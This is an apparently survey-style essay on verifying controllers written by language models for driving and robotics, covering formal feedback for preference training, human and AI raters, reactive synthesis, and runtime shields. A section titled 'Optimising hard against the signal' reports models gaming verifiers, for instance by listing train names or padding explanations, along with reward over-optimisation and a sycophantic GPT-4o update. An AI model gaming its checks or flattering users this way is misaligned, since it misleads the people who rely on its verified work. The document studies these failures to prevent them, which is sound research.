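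### Rare cases

A model checker examines every run that the environment model allows. A person who watches a few simulated drives can miss a rare fault, and a set of simulator recordings may not include it.

Reading the plan may work better, because the fault is often visible in the wording. Most of the faulty controllers in the Texas group's examples check something and then act on it too late. Raters could learn to ask whether each step rechecks everything its action depends on. They would probably still miss faults that follow no familiar pattern, which the model checker would catch as long as a rule covers them.

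Another difficulty with training on comparisons is that the raters may never see an unsafe drive. In *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles*, Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues (2023) asked eight people to choose between simulated drives that all obeyed the traffic rules. For one participant, they then tested whether standard preference models would choose a legal stop at a stop sign over an illegal one. A Bradley–Terry model chose the legal drive in 40% of pairs and a support vector machine in 31%, both below the 50% expected from random choice.

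After the researchers added 50 pairs of legal and illegal drives to the training data, the scores rose to 87% and 100%. The models could learn the rule from examples, but someone had to know which violations to include. The models were also small, with six input features, whereas a language model would start with some knowledge of stop signs.

Human raters have an advantage over the checker when the environment model is incomplete. The three-state model for left turns doesn't include drivers who run red lights, so plans earned no credit from the checker for watching for them. A rater who has nearly been hit by such a driver might well prefer a plan that includes this check.

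### Agreement between labels

Human raters often disagree. CH-Wang and colleagues had all their annotators compare the same 100 pairs and found a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If raters choose each answer equally often, a kappa of 0.47 means that two raters agree on about 74% of pairs.

A majority vote reduces random mistakes. If each of three raters is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. But raters can also disagree because their preferences differ, and CH-Wang and colleagues treat the variation in their detailed annotations as information about the breadth of human preferences. Treating disagreement this way makes sense when raters judge how gently a car should brake, but not when they judge whether it should avoid a pedestrian.

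AI judges agree with people fairly often on ordinary text. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) cites earlier work that found about 80% agreement between GPT-4o and human raters. The 2026 paper also found that people agree with each other more on pairs that AI models clearly separate. A project could therefore use AI ratings to decide which pairs need several human raters.

Judging whether an agent has obeyed a set of constraints seems harder. In *FormalJudge*, Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 judge the behaviour of agents built on seven language models. On one benchmark, its accuracy ranged from 53% to 72%, depending on the agent. Their method uses a language model only to supply simple facts, and a theorem prover to check whether these facts satisfy the constraints. On average, it improved on ordinary AI judges by 16.6%.

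The "correct" labels behind these figures came from a vote among three AI models, one of them Claude Opus 4.5, so the figures measure only how well each method reproduces that vote, not how well it agrees with people. Zhou and colleagues also have a language model write the constraints. In their example, a user wants a hotel booking to start on the day the flight arrives, but the formal version requires only that it start no earlier. The prover therefore rejects a booking that starts a day too soon but would accept one that starts four days late.

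A model checker always returns the same result for the same automaton, but DPO-AF as a whole is less repeatable because a language model first rewords the answer. Unless the researchers keep the rewording constant, the same answer could produce a safe controller one time and an unsafe one the next. They could measure this by converting each answer several times and counting how often its score changes.

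### What each kind of feedback can express

People can object to driving that breaks no rule, such as braking too hard, creeping towards pedestrians to hurry them or blocking a junction. They can also object to a rule itself, like the robot formula that forbids stopping at a clear stop sign.

Some of these objections could become rules. "Never brake harder than 3 metres per second squared" is easy to write in signal temporal logic, but someone has to choose the number, and passengers may prefer different limits. Human feedback is also limited here, because raters can't tell from five written steps how hard a car will brake. They would need to watch or experience the drive.

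Driving research already uses human feedback for such qualities. *Learning Personalized Driving Styles via Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) introduces TrajHF, which tunes a path-generating model to match human preferences about driving style. In *Learning Autonomous Driving Tasks via Human Feedbacks with Large Language Models* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 writes driving programs in the CARLA simulator and human drivers comment on the results. The system stores good programs and retrieves them for later tasks. With only 50 saved code snippets, it matched extensively trained reinforcement learning systems.

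*VL-DPO* (2026) gets its preference pairs from a vision-language model. Training on them improved a driving model's score for agreement with human ratings by 11.94% over the original model and by 4.07% over a version that had only imitated the best-rated human paths. The smaller figure better measures what the preferences added. The vision-language model provides the pairs before training, so the car doesn't need to run it on the road.

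A driving style that people prefer isn't necessarily safe. *DriveDPO* (2025) criticises TrajHF for not considering safety explicitly, and trains its own model to favour safer paths.

A plain comparison also doesn't record the reason for the choice. CH-Wang and colleagues asked annotators to mark the passages they liked or disliked and explain why. This took only 9% longer than a plain comparison. A language model then corrected the disliked passages one at a time, and each correction made a new training pair. The resulting model reached an Elo rating (a score based on wins and losses) of 1634 in human comparisons, compared with 1465 for a model trained on ordinary pairs.

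DPO-AF could do something similar with counterexamples. The right-turn counterexample identifies the step where the controller fails. A language model could rewrite that step, and the old and new answers would form a pair if the new one passes verification. However, CH-Wang and colleagues found that standard DPO failed badly on pairs that differed by a single edit, and they had to use a different loss.

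### Optimising hard against the signal

Every feedback signal approximates what people want, and with enough training a model can learn to exploit the difference. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls this over-optimisation. It differs from overfitting because the model gets better at earning the reward, even on new prompts, but the reward no longer matches the goal.

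Gao and colleagues measured the effect in 2023 with a fixed "gold" reward model that stood in for human raters. They trained a second reward model on its choices and optimised a language model against it. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the gold score first rises roughly with the square root of the KL distance from the original model, then falls, while the trained model's reward keeps rising. Because the gold score also comes from a model, the experiment shows how the scores of two reward models diverge, but not exactly when people would become dissatisfied.

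DPO can over-optimise even though it has no separate reward model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that this can begin before the first pass through the training data is complete. Collecting new human feedback and retraining the reward model slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the last.

Human preferences can also reward the wrong thing. The textbook describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the model so agreeable that it encouraged a user who claimed to be a god and a prophet. With driving plans, the equivalent risk is rewarding a long list of steps that sounds careful but leaves out a necessary check.

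Models can also exploit exact logical checks. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave language models descriptions of trains and asked for a logical rule explaining which ones travel east. A proper answer would be "a train goes east if it has a red car". Some models instead listed the eastbound trains by name, which satisfied a checker that tested only whether each train got the right label.

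The researchers detected this by renaming the trains and rechecking each answer, since a real rule still works after the change but a list of names doesn't. GPT-5-mini gave no such answers at its low reasoning setting, 32 at medium and 84 at high. The researchers also trained two copies of a model, changing only the checker. The copy trained with the original checker increasingly exploited it, while training with renamed trains kept the gap between the two checkers' scores near zero. The tests cover only one type of puzzle, but they show that a flaw in the original checker caused the exploitation and that a better checker removed it.

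*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes a disagreement about how much a checker's errors matter. One view is that training tolerates a checker with up to 20% noise, and that any cheating comes from the original model. The other is that training amplifies the errors. Results from *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* suggest that the kind of error matters. In its experiments, a model explains why an access-control program allowed or blocked an action, and an exact verifier identifies the facts that determined the decision.

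One weakened verifier accepts any set of facts that is enough to determine the decision, even if it includes irrelevant ones. A model trained with it learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight facts when only three mattered. Its score from this verifier reached 0.940 while its true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Models trained with the exact verifier reached 0.871 on average. Random noise slowed learning but didn't cause padding, and using a language model to identify the cited facts did no harm.

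DPO-AF is vulnerable to the more harmful kind of error, because a missing rule, such as the one about pedestrians during left turns, biases the feedback towards the same bad answers every time. In the access-control experiments, removing one important rule changed about 10% of all decisions.

Rules are easier to repair than a reward model, though. Once somebody notices that the left-turn rule is missing, they can add a single formula and have the checker rescore every answer the same day. Repairing a reward model takes new comparisons, more training and another test to see whether the fault is gone.

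### Combining rules with human ranking

Karagulle and colleagues combine the two kinds of feedback by using rules to determine what is safe and letting people choose among the safe options. They use a weighted form of signal temporal logic, which multiplies the margin for each requirement (negative for a violation) by a positive weight. If the drive must meet all the requirements, its score is the smallest weighted margin.

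Suppose that a car must keep a certain distance from a pedestrian and stay below a speed limit:

| Drive | Distance margin | Speed margin | Score with weights 1 and 0.4 | Score with weights 0.4 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.4 |
| C | −0.5 | 5 | −0.5 | −0.2 |

The first weights favour B and the second favour A, so the method can match either preference. But no positive weights can turn C's negative margin into a positive score, so C always ranks below both safe drives, and human choices can't override the rule. This matters because some drivers prefer an illegal rolling stop to a full one, as Karagulle and colleagues note.

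The researchers showed each participant 50 pairs, chose weights using 35 of them and tested the weights on the other 15. Weights found by random search predicted 77.0% of the test choices at the stop sign and 91.4% at a pedestrian crossing. The best standard preference model scored 76.7% and 88.7%, so the safety guarantee didn't make the predictions worse. The study was small, and the researchers found that even 50 pairs could overwhelm a participant.

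In *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*, Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay (2025) replace random search with an exact method. They first remove the parts of each formula that can't affect the score under any weights. They then take logarithms, which turn products of weights and margins into sums that a standard optimiser can handle. The method finds the weights that match as many human choices as possible, and it also works with rankings and demonstrations.

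A simpler option for DPO-AF would be to send only tied answers to people. In the earlier example, where four answers scored 15, 13, 13 and 9, a person would decide only between the two that scored 13. A rater could then distinguish between answers that the rules score equally, such as the parked car and the one that runs red lights.

Karagulle and colleagues guarantee that their formula never ranks an unsafe drive above a safe one, but a language model trained on the combined preferences could still produce an unsafe plan. Combining the preferences also wouldn't correct a bad rule if raters saw only answers that passed. With the misprinted stop-sign rule, they would never see a program that stops at a clear sign. Showing them a sample of rejected answers would help.

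### An experiment that would settle the question

No published study appears to compare formal, human and AI feedback on the same control tasks. A fair test would use one language model and one set of answer pairs. The model checker, a group of driving instructors and an AI judge would each label every pair, and the researchers would train a separate copy of the model on each set of labels with identical settings. A second test would give each method the same budget instead of the same number of pairs, because a larger number of cheap labels could make up for lower quality.

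The 15 training rules shouldn't decide the winner, since the model trained on them has an obvious advantage. Better measures would be:

- rules that none of the training labels used, checked in an environment model that includes bad drivers;
- the share of requested manoeuvres that each controller completes in a simulator;
- ratings of the simulated drives by people who don't know which model produced them.

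The researchers would need about 200 independent controllers from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between violation rates of 10% and 20%. They should also repeat the training with different samples of answers, because the result of a single run could be due to chance.

A much smaller study could test the claim that people would hardly notice the right-turn fault. Researchers could give driving instructors a mixture of sound plans and plans with known faults, ask them to mark anything dangerous, and count how many faults they find. Some of the instructors' other objections might also reveal rules that the rule book lacks.

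## Getting a verified controller without fine-tuning

Anyone with a model checker can get a verified controller without fine-tuning by drawing answers from the model until one passes every rule. Fine-tuning reduces the number of draws needed. Suppose that 30% of a model's answers pass and that fine-tuning would raise this to 80%. The average number of draws would fall from 3.3 to 1.25, saving about two answers per task. If the training data takes 2,000 verified answers, it would take about 960 tasks to save that many, and this leaves out the computation used for training.

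Without fine-tuning, a user with fewer tasks can sample several answers from the original model, repair the ones that fail, compute a controller directly from the rules, or check each action while the system runs.

### Sampling and checking

The user asks the language model for an answer, converts it into an automaton, checks the automaton against every rule, and repeats until an answer passes. If each answer passes with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n answers passes is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At a pass rate of 30%, at least one of ten answers passes 97% of the time.

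| Pass rate | Average number of answers needed | Answers for a 95% chance | Answers for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 5% | 20 | 59 | 90 |
| 10% | 10 | 29 | 44 |
| 30% | 3.3 | 9 | 13 |
| 50% | 2 | 5 | 7 |

Ten answers require at most 20 language model calls, including those for rewording, and 150 checks against the 15 driving rules. The answers don't depend on one another, so the user can generate and check them in parallel.

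A controller that passes verification satisfies every rule in the environment model, no matter how many other controllers failed first. Simulator tests can't guarantee this because they can miss rare violations. If 100 controllers each break a rule in 5% of drives, about eight of them would show no violations in 50 recorded drives. Anyone who selects a controller from recordings should test it again on new ones.

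The table is too optimistic if the model keeps making the same mistake. A model that always checks for cars in one step and turns in a later one will fail no matter how many times the user asks. Changing the prompt may help more than sampling more answers. In the robot-program experiment, adding one example program to the prompt worked as well as fine-tuning.

The first answer to pass may also be a controller that never moves, unless the rules include one for completing the task.

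### Repairing a failed answer

Sampling doesn't use the counterexamples, which could help correct a failed answer. In the road-crossing case, Yang and colleagues had a person read each counterexample and rewrite GPT-3's prompt until the third plan passed. Both times, the person did the difficult part, which was to work out the cause and name the correction. The first correction added a missing action, and the second added a crossing condition that covered both the light and the cars. GPT-3 only had to put these corrections into the steps.

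Yang and colleagues also describe an automatic method:

1. If the controller fails, ask the language model to break its steps into substeps.
2. Build a new controller and check it again.
3. Repeat until the controller passes or the plan reaches a maximum depth.
4. Starting from the deepest level, replace each group of substeps with the original step, and keep the simpler version if it still passes.

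One example task was crossing a road without a traffic light. The environment model checks whether the pedestrian looks left and right. The original plan failed this check, but the expanded one passed. The last stage removed the unnecessary substeps, including faulty ones that could make the pedestrian cross the road twice.

This method uses only the yes-or-no verification result, so it helps when a step is too vague but not necessarily when the logic is wrong. Substeps can make an outdated check worse because they add steps between checking and acting. If the plan still fails at the maximum depth, Yang and colleagues treat the task as impossible to represent by an automaton, but the plan may need a different condition rather than more detail. The last stage can also remove a sensible precaution that no rule requires.

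Later systems send the reason for the failure straight back to the language model. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) measures how much the content of this feedback matters. In its experiment, a language model answers questions about what a machine must do, and a solver checks each answer against the requirements.

| Feedback after a wrong answer | Final accuracy |
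|---|---|
| None | 55.4% |
| A message that the answer is wrong | 58.5% |
| The requirements it violates | 80.0% |
| The violated requirements and a counterexample | 98.5% |

These questions are about software rather than controllers, but they suggest that telling a model only that its answer was rejected helps little more than giving it no feedback. The repair prompt in *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning* (2026) is similarly specific. It contains the state where a planning program failed, the program's scores for that state and its successors, and every earlier attempt with its failure, so the model can avoid repeating mistakes.

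Automatic feedback can also improve the prompt instead of a single answer. In *LAD-VF*, Yang and colleagues use the share of violated rules as a loss, so breaking three of 15 rules gives a loss of 0.2. A language model then revises the prompt to reduce this loss. The revised prompt can be reused for later tasks, but it left more violations than fine-tuning did.

Model checking can also catch conversion errors. *Towards An LLM-Driven Unified Conversion Framework for BT and FSM* (2026) describes a system that converts state machines into behaviour trees and back. It uses NuSMV to compare the behaviour of both versions and returns any inconsistency to the language model. GLM2FSA has no such check because it starts from English, which NuSMV can't read.

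*Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Arya, Mora and colleagues, 2026) compares repair with starting again. Its language models write ordered lists of rules for moving a robot through a grid, such as allowing a move if it leads closer to the goal and doesn't hit a wall. A move goes in the intended direction 70% of the time and slips to each side 15% of the time, so the requirements are probabilistic. For example, the robot must have at least a 0.7 probability of avoiding a moving obstacle on its way to each goal. PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, tests whether a rule list meets the requirements even if the robot always makes the worst move the list allows.

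One early rule list avoided the obstacle with a probability of 0.187. The feedback identified a state from which many runs failed, the rule that applied there, and the risk of each move. It left out the best move so that the model would correct the rule instead of memorising one decision. The model then revised the rule to exclude every move that could slip into the obstacle's path, which removed that risk wherever the rule applied.

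Arya and colleagues found that this feedback produced verified controllers more often than independent restarts did. Their complete method, which also makes small automatic edits to the best lists, produced rule lists that passed on about 90% of new grid worlds. Decision trees and policies trained by reinforcement learning reached at most 77%.

The system also keeps verified rule lists in a library. For a new map, it first checks the current list, then the others, and prompts the language model for a new one only if none passes. Checking a stored list was 15 to 103 times faster than computing a controller for that map.

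A repaired controller has the same guarantee as a sampled one if the user checks it against all the rules again, since fixing one fault can introduce another. Repair can take longer than sampling because each attempt has to wait for the previous result. Repair is most useful when independent answers keep failing in the same way.

### Computing a controller from the rules

Reactive synthesis builds a controller from a specification, without a plan from a language model. It treats control as a game in which the environment chooses which propositions are true at each moment, such as "car from left", and the controller responds with an action. The controller wins if the resulting infinite run satisfies the specification, and a correct controller must win whatever the environment does.

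For safety rules, the algorithm works backwards:

1. Mark every state in which a rule has already been broken.
2. Mark every state from which the environment can force the controller into a marked state.
3. Repeat the second step until there is nothing new to mark.

From every unmarked state, the controller has a safe response to anything the environment does. A table of these responses is a controller that is correct by construction. If the starting state is marked, no controller can satisfy the rules. The calculation for liveness rules is more complicated, but it also produces either a controller or a proof that none exists.

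A failed model check, by contrast, rules out only one controller. The difference matters for the 15 driving rules because no controller can satisfy them all if any situation can follow any other. In that environment, the light can stay green while cars keep coming from the left and a pedestrian remains in front of the car. Rule 9 then forbids turning and rule 14 forbids going straight, so the car must stop, but rule 10 requires it to eventually do something other than stop. Sampling, repair and fine-tuning could therefore never produce a controller that satisfies all 15 rules in this environment.

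One solution is to assume that moments with no car from the left and no pedestrian on the right keep recurring. The algorithm could then return a controller that turns right in one of these gaps, stops for at least a moment, and turns right again in a later gap. This controller satisfies all 15 rules even if the user wanted to drive straight. A language model would be unlikely to produce it, because the request is to drive straight. Synthesis uses only the formulas, so the user has to write the task as a formula too.

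LTL synthesis can also take an enormous amount of computation. Pnueli and Roni Rosner showed in 1989 that it takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. A formula of length n can need an automaton with about 2ⁿ states, and making that automaton deterministic, so that the algorithm can use it in the game, can add a second exponential. For scale, 2^(2⁵) is about 4.3 billion and 2^(2⁶) is about 18 billion billion. Many useful formulas take far less computation, but a user can't assume that a given formula will.

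A cheaper option is generalized reactivity of rank 1, or GR(1), a fragment of LTL whose main form is

(□◇a₁ ∧ … ∧ □◇aₘ) → (□◇g₁ ∧ … ∧ □◇gₙ).

A GR(1) specification requires the controller to achieve each goal gⱼ infinitely often if each assumption aᵢ about the environment holds infinitely often. It can also include starting conditions and safety rules that relate one step to the next. Synthesis time grows polynomially with the number of states in the game, but that number doubles with each new proposition.

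All 15 driving rules fit this form with a few extra variables. For example, the pedestrian rule □(pedestrian → ◇ stop) needs a variable that becomes true when a pedestrian appears and false when the car stops. The goal is for that variable to be false infinitely often. Without these extra variables, ten propositions and four actions give only 4,096 combinations, so the game is small.

When no controller exists, the algorithm can return a counterstrategy, which describes how the environment can defeat every controller. *INPROVF* (2025) uses counterstrategies to repair robot controllers whose assumptions about the environment have failed. A language model suggests new skills for the robot. If the specification still has no solution, the system uses the counterstrategy to explain the problem in English before the next attempt.

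Some researchers have also asked language models to do the synthesis. *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?* (2026) prompts them to write a state machine for the model checker nuXmv that satisfies a given LTL specification. The state machine must be checked like any other sampled answer, because it is not correct by construction.

### From an English request to a controller

A language model can still help with synthesis by translating the user's request into LTL. Bayat and colleagues built a pipeline that does this for a two-wheeled vehicle moving among coloured regions:

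1. Before any request arrives, a program divides the vehicle's possible positions and movements into a finite abstract system.
2. A language model translates the request into LTL.
3. Fixed grammatical rules turn the formula back into English, and the user confirms that it is what they meant.
4. The program combines the formula's automaton with the abstract system and solves the resulting game.
5. It converts the solution into a controller for the vehicle.

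Claude Opus 4.7 translated 48.37% of the requests correctly. Synthesis found a controller for 97.27% of the correct formulas that the software supports, and every controller satisfied its formula. A controller counted as found if it could win from at least one starting state, which may not be where the vehicle is.

The translation is the weak point. The user's confirmation should catch some errors, but Bayat and colleagues leave measuring its effect to future work. The software also supports only formulas with a suitable deterministic automaton, which excludes requests such as "eventually stay in the green region forever".

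*NL2RCtrl* (Bayat and Jungers, 2026) replaces the user's confirmation with a statistical guarantee. It uses DeepSeek V4 Pro to translate each request ten times, then groups the equivalent formulas. The controller must satisfy the formulas from the k largest groups at once. If synthesis fails, the system abstains.

The strictest reading of the earlier example, "If there is ever a pedestrian, never turn right", forbids all right turns if a pedestrian appears at any time, even after the turn. A controller that satisfies this reading also satisfies the two weaker ones, so it is safe whichever the user meant. But if a pedestrian could always appear later, the controller can never turn right. If the user also asks for a right turn, no controller can satisfy both requirements.

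Bayat and Jungers choose k with 300 specifications whose correct formulas they know. The guarantee limits the probability that the system issues a controller that violates the user's intended requirement. It assumes that new requests resemble the calibration examples. They tested the method on 826 other specifications:

| Method | Wrong formula and controller issued | Controller issued | Share of issued controllers with a wrong formula |
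|---|---|---|---|
| One translation, no guarantee | 22.68% | 88.54% | 25.6% |
| Risk limit of 25% | 22.89% | 89.54% | 25.6% |
| Risk limit of 20% | 16.40% | 86.33% | 19.0% |
| Risk limit of 15% | 13.49% | 84.55% | 16.0% |
| Risk limit of 10% | 0% | 0% | None issued |

"Wrong" here means the combined formula doesn't guarantee the intended one. The last column divides the first percentage by the second. This ratio may overstate the danger, because a controller can satisfy the intended requirement even if the combined formula doesn't guarantee it.

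Neither the 15% limit nor the 10% limit gives results good enough for a car. At the 15% limit, the method combines three readings, which reduces the risk of a single translation by about two-fifths while issuing almost as many controllers. That is a good tradeoff, but up to 16% of the controllers it issues could still do the wrong thing. At the 10% limit, no value of k was safe enough on the calibration examples, so the system refused every request.

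The synthesis was more reliable than the translation. Given the correct formulas, it found controllers for 88.10% of them, ran out of time or memory on 8.53%, and reported that the other 3.37% had no solution.

### Checking actions during operation

The methods described so far verify a controller before it acts. A monitor reads observations and actions as they occur and reports violations. A shield blocks an unsafe action before the system carries it out. A shield for rule 5 would reject "turn right" whenever a car is coming from the left or a pedestrian is on the right. This would have stopped the five-step controller from acting on its outdated check, even if no one had found the fault beforehand.

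A shield that checks only the next action can act too late. If a car takes two time steps to brake, the shield has to block acceleration while there is still room to stop. A full shield therefore solves the safety game in advance and allows only actions that keep the car in states from which it can always avoid a collision. The language model can choose freely among these actions.

A shield formally guarantees that safety rules hold if its environment model is complete and its sensors are accurate. It can't make a language model finish a task, because blocking an action doesn't supply a better one. At each step, it only has to look up the safe actions, which is much faster than asking a language model for a new plan.

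In *LogicGuard* (Gokhale, Srivastava and Bullo, 2025), a language model writes the rules as well. GPT-4.1 chooses actions, and a program blocks any that violate the current LTL rules and prompts the model for another. After each complete run, a second model, o3-mini, checks it for mistakes and wasted actions and proposes new rules. In Minecraft, for example, one rule prevents an agent that already has a wooden pickaxe from making another.

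On 100 simulated household tasks, the completion rate rose from 47% to 72%. The second model reviewed only the failed tasks, for up to two rounds, so some of this gain may come from extra attempts. In Minecraft, the share of failed actions fell from 23% to 4.5%, and the average number of actions needed to mine a diamond fell from 45.5 to 35.8. The agent succeeded in all five runs with the rules and in four of five without them.

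Gokhale and colleagues say the rules guarantee protection from unsafe behaviour, but the system removes a rule that blocks actions too often. This is reasonable for a rule about pickaxes, since an overly strict rule could leave the agent stuck. It would be dangerous for a rule about pedestrians, because the system would remove the rule just when the language model kept proposing actions that break it. Safety rules need to be permanent, and people should write or at least approve them.

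Temporal logic can also guide a robot's movements while it carries out a plan. *STeP* (Torshizi, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-5.4 to translate an instruction into a signal temporal logic formula. A program splits the formula into subtasks, each of which keeps the constraints that apply throughout, such as staying away from an obstacle. A conventional planner finds a path, and a controller adjusts the robot's movements using a 1.6-second lookahead. If the robot violates a constraint or misses a deadline, the system prompts GPT-5.4 for a new plan and includes the recent robustness scores.

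On 49 simulated tasks with added constraints, the robot succeeded without a violation 80% of the time. A version that gave the controller a cost function instead of a temporal logic formula succeeded 20% of the time. SmolVLA, a learned policy that goes directly from images and instructions to actions, succeeded 14% of the time. In the simulator, the system read the exact positions of objects instead of detecting them with a camera.

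The robot still violated a constraint in 20% of runs. This can happen partly because the controller balances the robustness score against other aims, such as following the planned path and moving smoothly. A shield would not let those aims outweigh the constraint. The short horizon is another weakness, because a deadline has little influence until it is less than two seconds away.

The feedback helps the robot recover. In one test, a bottle prevented a drawer from closing. The system succeeded in 11 of 20 trials with the record of earlier scores, which showed that the drawer had stopped moving while still open, and in four without it.

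### Choosing a method

The choice depends mainly on how many tasks there are, how complete the rules are, and how much time the system has to respond.

| Situation | Best starting point | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Occasional requests, and some answers already pass | Sampling | Time for several answers |
| Occasional requests, and answers keep failing in the same way | Repair | Counterexamples that the language model can use |
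| A small environment and rules that fully describe the task | Reactive synthesis | Correct formulas, including one for the task |
| A controller or language model that nobody can verify in advance | A shield | Reliable observations and permanent safety rules |
| Many similar tasks, a small on-board model, or little time to respond | Fine-tuning | Enough tasks to repay the cost of training |

Sampling is the easiest method to try first because it uses the same environment model, rules and conversion as DPO-AF. If most answers pass, fine-tuning will add little. If none pass, the user should run synthesis before fine-tuning to find out whether any controller can satisfy the rules.

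For a small set of junctions with good rules, synthesis is better than fine-tuning because it doesn't depend on luck. The language model is more useful when tasks are varied or hard to describe in formulas.

The strongest argument for fine-tuning is that it saves time. If a robot's own computer takes five seconds to generate and check each answer, then at a pass rate of 30%, a 99% chance of finding a passing answer requires 13 attempts, or 65 seconds. At 80%, it requires three attempts, or 15 seconds. A large remote model might do as well without fine-tuning, but a robot can't rely on one where it has no connection.

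A robot may not have time to check even one controller. In that case, its operator can verify controllers for the expected tasks in advance and store them, as Arya and colleagues do, and use a shield for new tasks. Fine-tuning doesn't remove the need for these safeguards. If 95% of a tuned model's controllers pass verification, about 50 of every 1,000 unchecked controllers would still break a rule.
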